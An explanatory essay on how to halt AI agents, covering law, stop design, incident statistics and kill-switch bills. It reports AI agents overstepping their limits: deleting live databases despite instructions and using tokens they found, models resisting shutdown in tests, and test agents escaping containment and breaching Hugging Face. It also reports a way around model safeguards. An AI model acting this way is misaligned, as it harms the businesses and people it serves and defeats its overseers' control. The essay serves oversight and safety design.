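In theory the presumption is weak, because a defendant can rebut it with some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system was reliable. But that evidence usually consists of error logs and bug reports, which the other side holds. Defenders of the presumption can answer that the convictions resulted from the Post Office's breach of its duty to disclose known bugs, and the Court of Appeal did quash 39 convictions in 2021 largely on that ground. Still, disclosure depends on the honesty and competence of the party with most to hide, and the presumption gives that party little reason to look hard for faults. A better rule would make whoever relies on a system's output produce its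 record of known errors first, at least where someone's liberty or livelihood is at stake.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025. At the end of that year the presumption still stood.

### What a suspended seller can demand

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules for an agent depend on its field, its actions and the people it affects, not on how its makers built it. At the marketplace, they also depend on the seller's legal form. The GDPR protects human beings, so it protects a sole trader but not a limited company, even if their businesses are otherwise identical.

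Companies can still rely on the Digital Services Act and the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation. The 2019 regulation requires marketplaces to give business sellers reasons for a suspension, and all but small platforms must offer a free complaints procedure. The EU is about to repeal parts of this regulation, but the May 2026 Council draft would keep its rules on suspensions and complaints for now.

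| What the seller needs | Sole trader | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Statement of reasons under the platform rules; explanation of the automated decision under the GDPR | Statement of reasons under the platform rules |
| Route of challenge | Free complaint to the marketplace; complaint to a data protection authority | Free complaint to the marketplace |
| Reviewer | Human intervention under the GDPR; staff supervision under the Digital Services Act | Staff supervision under the Digital Services Act |
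| Repair | Reinstatement; damages, including for distress under the GDPR | Reinstatement; damages for financial loss |

The marketplace could argue that automated suspension is necessary for its contracts with sellers. If that argument is accepted, the sole trader has the right to contest the decision but not to avoid it. The marketplace might also argue that the Digital Services Act covers suspensions over illegal or forbidden listings, but not over suspicious behaviour. Article 86 of the AI Act probably helps neither seller, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection and doesn't obviously cover people who sell goods.

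None of these rules requires the marketplace to pay seller 4412 the withheld 400 euros by Saturday. "Without undue delay" could mean days, and a small seller may have to pay suppliers on Monday. The marketplace could adopt a stricter rule, such as releasing withheld payouts after 48 hours unless a staff member has found evidence of fraud in that particular case.

### Appeals at machine speed

At 20 appeals an hour, eight hours a day, staff would need more than 23 working days to hear all 3,780 sellers wrongly suspended over the weekend. Adding reviewers helps a little, but software can always make decisions faster than people can reconsider them. On this view, appeals are a courtesy to the few who get a hearing, and the organisation would do better to put the effort into testing the agent and limiting what it may do.

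The arithmetic is right if each appeal settles only one case, but the 3,780 sellers have the same complaint, so the marketplace needs to find the fault only once. It can use its log to list every account suspended since the update, about 4,400 including some 630 that the agent would have suspended without it. Staff could run the list through the agent's previous version, reinstate everyone it would have left alone, and review the rest individually. If Australia's department had treated Carney's rulings this way in 2017, it could have stopped the scheme more than two years earlier.

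Appeals also give the marketplace information it lacks. If one in twenty honest sellers complains promptly, staff will have about 18 complaints by midnight on Friday. Appeals would also help if the agent began suspending honest sellers instead of fraudsters while the hourly number of suspensions stayed the same. Staff would receive fewer complaints in that case, but reviewers would find nearly all of them justified.

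Complaints are a biased sample, however. Fraudsters complain too, and can have software write convincing appeals. Honest people often give up, as most of those who paid Robodebt demands presumably did, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works. Someone also has to see the complaints together to notice a pattern. Staff on the Horizon helpline often told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems. The marketplace should therefore count complaints and reversals by cause, and send the figures to someone with the authority to pause the agent.

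## Stoppable control: what it takes to halt running software

Suppose the person who receives those figures decides at ten on Friday evening to stop the fraud agent, and an engineer closes the program. Honest sellers keep losing their accounts, because the seller database is still working through a batch of forty suspensions that the agent sent shortly before. The agent had also passed some accounts to a second agent, which has its own key and is still suspending sellers.

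To halt an agent properly, staff have to bring everything it has started to a safe state, where the halted system causes no further harm. This takes longer than closing a program, and doing the steps in the wrong order can add to the damage.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

On 5 July 2013 a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts what followed. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. The locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrics, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. The train had stopped hours earlier,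 but it was never in a safe state because it would stay in place only while a locomotive was running.

Designers of industrial machines plan for this problem. The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which differ in when the machine loses power.

| Stop category | What happens to the machine | Rough equivalent for the fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Cancel the agent's key at once, even halfway through a suspension |
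| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Let the agent finish or undo the current suspension, then cancel its key |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Block further suspensions, but leave the agent running so that staff can examine it |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. For the fraud agent, which wrongly suspends about one seller a minute, category 1 is probably the better choice. A controlled stop that takes two minutes means about two more wrongful suspensions, but it leaves none half done. If an agent were emptying bank accounts, letting it run for two more minutes could do far more harm than stopping it abruptly and leaving some transactions half done.

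### Four kinds of stop

Perez, a law professor, distinguishes four kinds of stop, each named after a technology. The simplest is the escalator, where anyone can see the danger and may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe. Even this kind of stop can fail. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

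A process plant, such as a refinery, is harder to stop because stopping is dangerous. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in check, and a sudden halt can release them. Trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Automatic systems back them up, and engineers commonly design these so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. The train at Lac-Mégantic lacked this protection, and it rolled away when its air brakes weakened after the locomotive's engine was shut down.

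A stopped train endangers the one behind it. The 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat silence afterwards as a danger signal. Today, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations usually only alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely. Stopping a train therefore takes coordination between people who each know only part of the situation.

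Perez regards AI agents as harder to stop than either the plant or the railway because they combine the different problems of both. An abrupt halt can leave work half done, and the work is spread over several systems. There are at least six places to intervene: the AI model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and intervening at any one of them does not stop everything. If the developer stops the model from answering, tools may still carry out instructions they have already received. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent may try another. Stopping the agent at any of these places also does not recall an email it has already sent.

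### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a halt must not depend on the agent's cooperation. As Perez explains, a model only produces a request, such as "suspend seller 4412", and an ordinary program carries it out. The deployer can stop that program whatever the model produces, for example by cancelling the program's key or closing its account. Telling the agent to stop is fine as a first attempt, but the deployer must also be able to cut off its access.

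The marketplace could also apply the railway's rule about silence by giving the agent a key that expires every ten minutes unless a separate monitoring program renews it. If the monitor breaks down or loses contact, the agent loses its access. The drawback is that a faulty monitor will sometimes halt an agent that was working well.

An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. The check on who is giving the order should therefore also sit outside the agent.

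### Halting an agent step by step

At the marketplace, a full halt would have six steps.

1. Refuse new tasks. Staff close the queue that feeds the agent and switch off its scheduled jobs. If they skip this step, the next scheduled job may start a fresh copy of the agent after everyone has gone home.
2. Revoke credentials. Staff cancel the agent's keys and end any sessions already open. If they only close the program, a copy started on another server can use the same keys. Some systems go on accepting a temporary pass until it expires, so staff should also test that the old access no longer works.
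3. Halt sub-agents. Staff use the delegation records to find every agent working on the fraud agent's behalf, and stop those too. Otherwise the second agent carries on with its own key.
4. Settle or reverse actions in progress. Staff cancel the forty waiting suspensions and complete or undo any that are half finished. If they don't, the marketplace might withhold a seller's money without ever sending a notice, which would leave the seller with nothing to appeal against. The agent has lost its keys by now, so a person or a separate program has to do this work.
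5. Preserve evidence. Staff copy the logs, the agent's instructions and its stored memory to a place the agent can't write to. If they wipe or reinstall the server first, they may never find out what the update changed. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs.
6. Check the safe state before restart. Staff confirm that suspensions have stopped and that nothing is still waiting. They restart the agent only once someone has found the fault and tested the repair. If they restart it sooner, the same fault begins again, possibly with fewer people watching.

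If the agent is doing serious harm, staff should change the order and revoke its credentials first. Evidence can disappear at any stage, so from the day the agent starts work, its logs should go to a separate store.

Staff can only check for a safe state if someone has decided beforehand what it is. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but doesn't define the term. If the marketplace releases every payout while the fraud agent is off, fraudsters get paid, but if it holds every payout, honest sellers don't. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent's previous version flag suspicious accounts, have staff decide on those, and pay everyone else as usual. The marketplace would need to have kept that version and tested the arrangement before an emergency, when there is little time to do either.

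### What a delay costs

A simple formula estimates how much harm an agent does before it stops:

harm = rate × harm per action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose staff take three hours to notice the fraud agent's fault, one hour to decide on a halt and half an hour to carry it out. If the agent suspends 60 honest sellers an hour and withholds 400 euros from each, it suspends 270 of them and withholds 108,000 euros in those 4.5 hours. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

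| Change | Hours until halt | Honest sellers suspended | Euros withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 270 | 108,000 |
| Halve the time to detect | 3 | 180 | 72,000 |
| Halve the time to decide | 4 | 240 | 96,000 |
| Halve the time to halt | 4.25 | 255 | 102,000 |
| Cap all suspensions at 20 an hour | 4.5 | about 77 | about 31,000 |

A faster stop button helps least, because pressing it was already the shortest part of the delay. The cap of 20 suspensions an hour helps most. The faulty agent tries to suspend about 70 sellers an hour, 60 of them honest, and the cap would reduce the honest sellers suspended to about 17 an hour. The agent would reach the cap within about 17 minutes, which could trigger an alert and lead to faster detection. However, it would catch only about three fraudsters an hour instead of ten.

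The formula is crude because it treats 400 euros withheld for an hour the same as 400 euros withheld for a week, although a week's delay might put a small seller out of business. Time to detect also has to include the time staff need to understand what they see. Perez cites a 2014 chemical leak that killed four workers at a DuPont plant in Texas. Alarms sounded in the control room, but the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensation in the pipes.

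### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated system for sending orders to the market went wrong. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

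In the days before, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still held old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Certain orders carried a marker that was supposed to activate the new software, but on the eighth server it activated Power Peg. The old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. A change in 2005 had disabled the count, and nobody had retested the code, so it kept sending orders after Knight had filled the customer's order.

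An internal system began warning Knight's staff at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display it, and nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Trades from several sources ended up in the same account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each came from. They also had no procedure for such an incident. The technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

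In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The company lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

Knight's staff saw the problem soon after the market opened and spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. Repairing the system seemed quicker than disconnecting it and would have kept customers' orders flowing, but the technicians were guessing at the cause. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system before diagnosing the fault would have cost far less. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

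### Kill functions for trading firms

The US rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to the markets. A broker must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or look erroneous or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but the law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, took the SEC's order against Knight to mean that brokers should also have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

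EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, explicitly requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

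Cancelling unexecuted orders alone would have done little to help Knight, because the market was filling its orders within moments and the servers kept sending more. An automatic limit like the one the US rule requires would have blocked new orders as soon as the firm exceeded it. The fraud agent needs both a cap that automatically blocks further suspensions and a command that cancels those still in the queue.

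Trading firms send their orders through a small number of connections to the exchanges, so they can put a check on each connection. An agent with a browser, an email account and a payment card has many more ways to act. Its deployer has to route them all through one checkpoint or be ready to close each one separately.

### When one action does the damage

The formula assumes that harm builds up over time. If a single action does all the damage, the harm is complete before anyone can detect it, so even a perfect stop button cannot prevent it.

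In July 2025, a Replit agent wiped Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model, and nothing prevented the agent from wiping the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then separated test databases from live ones and introduced a "planning-only" mode, in which the agent can discuss changes without touching the live code.

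On 24 April 2026 something similar happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion.

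The backups appeared to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

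### Approvals, delays and backups

Nobody could have stopped the deletion in time, so the remedies have to limit what one action can do. A token limited to the test environment would have helped, because it could not have been used on the live database. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit tokens to a single project or environment, but admitted that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious. The blogger genxjamerican, in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, partly blames Crane for this reason.

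Crane wants destructive commands to require an approval that an agent can't give itself. A prompt to type the volume's name wouldn't be enough, because an agent could do that too. A message to a manager's phone would work better, if the agent has no access to the phone. Approval requests also need to be rare. Claude Code users approved nearly every request they saw, and a manager who gets fifty a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

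A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to change their minds when they deleted a volume through its website, but commands sent by other software took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee confirmed in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software commands (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

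Perez suggests that the law should require similar delays, such as a hold on a transfer before settlement, for other actions that are hard to undo. He would require them only when the potential harm justifies the wait, and would make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. The delay also needs to be long enough for staff to notice the action. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday evening, 15 hours before staff return at nine on Monday morning.

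Backups are the last resort. They need to be somewhere the agent can't reach, under credentials it doesn't have. Perez also recommends keeping some copies offline and regularly testing that backups can be restored. The age of the latest backup determines how much data a company loses. With nightly backups, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. But a backup can't recall an email or retrieve a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. For actions like these, a deployer has to rely on approvals and delays.

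## Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

Suppose the marketplace has a tested way to halt its fraud agent. At seven on Friday evening, an analyst sees suspensions rising and doesn't know why. The update may have gone wrong, or a gang of fraudsters may be opening accounts before the weekend. The analyst knows how to halt the agent, but not whether analysts are allowed to, or whether the rise in suspensions is enough evidence.

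### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the ability to stop a machine depends on institutions as much as on a switch. He divides the issue into four questions.

| Question | Perez's term | At the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped, how quickly, and with what side effects? | Technical affordances | New suspensions, within minutes, but some fraudsters will get through |
| Who may stop it, and against whose objection? | Interruption authority | The analyst, or only a director |
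| What evidence is enough? | Epistemic triggers | An unexplained rise, or proof of a fault |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Epistemic standing | Only that of staff, or also that of sellers who complain |

Unlike someone on an escalator, a refinery worker who notices a danger may not be allowed to stop anything. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The marketplace could likewise let anyone who reads sellers' complaints recommend a halt and let the analyst on duty order it.

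A working switch settles only whether a system can be stopped. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides disagreed about who should have the power to withdraw a model, what evidence justified withdrawing it, and whose judgment of its safety should prevail. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

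### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens when AI systems cause harm, using the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had mostly fixed in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

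In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. Perez therefore records no stop for a security robot that knocked down a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32 cases.

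Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it, or nobody had built the technology to do it.

| Incidents with a missing means to stop | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
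| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that were not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases (80%). Perez concludes that stopping AI is mostly a legal and institutional problem, except where the harm is physical or the system is an agent.

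That conclusion depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a legal right to have the content removed. Someone else could classify them as cases of missing technology, on the ground that platforms lacked a reliable way to screen such content. Perez tested this by reclassifying 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the two models, and the share classified as missing authority fell to 68%. But both models had cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all of those counted as missing technology, the share would be about 41%.

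The study has other weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely makes the news, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often people stop AI systems in general. In 80% of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

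There is even less evidence about organisations that run software agents. Of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The study therefore gives good reason to ask who has the authority to stop a system, but it can't show whether authority or technology is the bigger problem for an agent like the marketplace's.

### Forty sets of rules

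Perez looked for stopping powers in forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. He counted an instrument as having a binding stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the system to be built so that it could be halted. Only seven of the forty qualified.

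Four of the seven apply only to a service or someone's use of it. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Two Chinese measures and Korea's newer AI law allow authorities to suspend a service or order a company to end a violation.

The EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's AI law apply to a system while it is running. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. It puts no single agency in charge, so each could wait for another to act. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a suspension themselves.

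None of the forty instruments fully explains how several companies should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve, or when they may restart the system. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying the development or release of a dangerous model, but not halting one already in use.

### The EU's stop button

Suppose an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. Article 14(4)(e) requires the vendor to build the agent so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26(5), the employer must monitor the agent following the vendor's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent's use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

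Suppose a recruiter notices that the agent has rejected every applicant over fifty. The Act doesn't specify whether the recruiter may stop it or has to ask the head of personnel first, how many rejections are enough to justify stopping it, or who decides that it can run again. The employer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspect a risk, relying mainly on instructions written by the vendor, which has an interest in keeping the employer as a customer. Public authorities can't use the stop button. They can order a vendor to withdraw or recall a system, but this can take weeks.

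Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since one statute can't set a threshold for both recruitment software and power stations. A technical standard on human oversight could add detail. In April 2026 Nannini and colleagues described it as a working draft and reported that the standards bodies aimed to finish their work by the end of the year. But each employer will still have to decide who in the company may halt an agent, because a standard for vendors can't settle that.

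The employer also has time to prepare, because the delay to the high-risk rules covers both duties.

| Provision of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Built-in ability to stop, Article 14(4)(e) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| Deployer's duty to suspend use, Article 26(5) | Postponed to the same date |
| National authorities' powers over risky or undocumented high-risk systems, Articles 82 and 83 | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but dependent on the postponed definition of high risk |
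| European Commission's power to have a general-purpose AI model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, Article 93 | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |

The marketplace probably can't rely on Articles 14 and 26 even after 2027, since its fraud agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. It will have to write its own rules on who may stop the agent.

### Kill-switch bills in the United States

No US law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, and the Commerce Department had to use export controls against Anthropic's models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a running system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.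 Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

The bill would cover only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary could then order them to slow a system down or shut it off. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

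Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The breach began in a test, and an unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power in time. He thinks misuse is more likely, and fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. His point about timing is strong, because the Secretary could act only after a covered incident, which a company would have up to 15 days to report. But requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown would still be useful, because they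 could use it themselves within minutes.

Perez sees two further gaps. An order would have no time limit, and the bill doesn't set conditions for restarting the system. The bill would give a company 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would require a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

California came close to a similar requirement. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The state's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, but it doesn't give the office that receives the reports power to halt the model. None of the California statutes that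 Perez surveyed requires anyone to verify that a shutdown mechanism works.

### How OpenAI decided not to stop, and then to stop

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off. Readers can follow the company's decisions in its technical report on what went wrong, published that August.

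| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in one of the tests | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
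| 7 July | Staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about | The tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Staff didn't know that agents were attacking another company | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A new alert arrived just after noon | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence connected the agents to the breach | Staff finished blocking new test runs and informed Hugging Face |
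| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers.

The advice of 27 June was easier to defend at the time than it is now. Responders had traced the alert to a test designed to make agents behave like attackers, and staff would never finish such a test if they halted it every time an agent did something suspicious. But the responders apparently didn't connect the alert with the fact that another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. According to the report, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages.

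The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and tested the repair against that incident, but they did not test whether the agents would look for other weaknesses. The agents were just as inclined to do so, and within a day they were back on the internet. It would have been better to restart only once staff could explain why the agents had left the test and had evidence that they could no longer do so.

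Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI had the missing information but didn't know about the breach until Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every use of the model's family was shut down, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

This account comes from the company that made the mistakes, although outside investigators have also examined the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's staff may have been unlucky to be first, but responders at other companies will probably face the same decision.

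### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed its policy and now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The alerts come from automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning and check their actions. OpenAI aims for staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment.

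The new rule requires someone to show that a test is safe to continue, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer within a short time, which would cover situations like the director being on the plane.

The new rule depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June, the responders found out which test had caused their alert, which many engineers would call an explanation. Under a loose reading of the rule, they could then have closed the alert and let the test run. The rule works only if staff have to show that the activity is harmless, not just where it comes from.

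OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company tuned the system after learning what to look for. And an alert had already reached its staff two weeks before the breach.

The rule also allows some harm. If a notification takes 30 minutes and the investigation another 30, an agent can run for an hour before anyone pauses it. At the marketplace, 60 honest sellers would lose their accounts in that time. The rule cannot stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

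### When stopping should be the default

People fear mistaken stops for good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It posted prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The authority had probably given too much weight to frequent small harms compared with a rare terrible one.

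The marketplace can make this comparison with a simple formula. While staff investigate an alert, they can leave the agent running or pause it. Pausing costs the same whether or not the agent is faulty, because fraud goes undetected either way. Leaving it running does harm only if the fault is real. Staff should therefore pause the agent when:

chance that the fault is real × harm per hour if it is > cost per hour of pausing

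Suppose a wrongful suspension costs an honest seller 100 euros in lost sales and trouble. A faulty agent that wrongly suspends 60 honest sellers an hour then does 6,000 euros of harm an hour. Suppose also that pausing the agent lets through ten fraudsters an hour, who each do 200 euros of harm, for a total of 2,000 euros. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent is faulty is above a third.

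| Situation | Cost of pausing per hour | Harm per hour if the fault is real | Pause if the chance of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for the agent | €2,000 | €6,000 | 33% |
| The agent's previous version flags accounts and staff decide | €500 | €6,000 | 8% |
| No substitute, and the agent could make large payments that nobody can recover | €2,000 | €200,000 | 1% |

The substitute makes a large difference. By preparing one in advance, the marketplace can afford to stop the agent on much weaker evidence.

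Staff will rarely know the chance of a fault, but they can estimate it from past alerts. Suppose two in every 100 alerts are real. At 2%, the marketplace shouldn't pause the agent as soon as an alert arrives, even with a substitute ready. But most false alarms have an obvious explanation. If staff can clear 90 of the 98 within half an hour, ten alerts are left, and two of those are real. The chance of a fault is then 20%, well above 8%. This higher chance among alerts that staff still can't explain after 30 minutes is the best argument for a rule like OpenAI's.

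So the marketplace should pause the agent by default if a substitute is ready and staff have not explained an alert within a fixed time. If the agent could do serious harm that nobody can undo, even 2% is above the threshold, so the agent should pause as soon as the alert arrives and staff should investigate afterwards. Without a substitute, 20% does not justify a full pause in the first row of the table, but staff could still cap the agent's suspensions or stop it from withholding new payouts while they investigate.

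OpenAI's tests were a clear case for stopping by default. Pausing them would have delayed some research, while the possible harm included an attack on another company. The default has to be different where stopping is itself dangerous. A hospital that relies on an agent to sort emergency patients needs staff who can take over before it switches the agent off.

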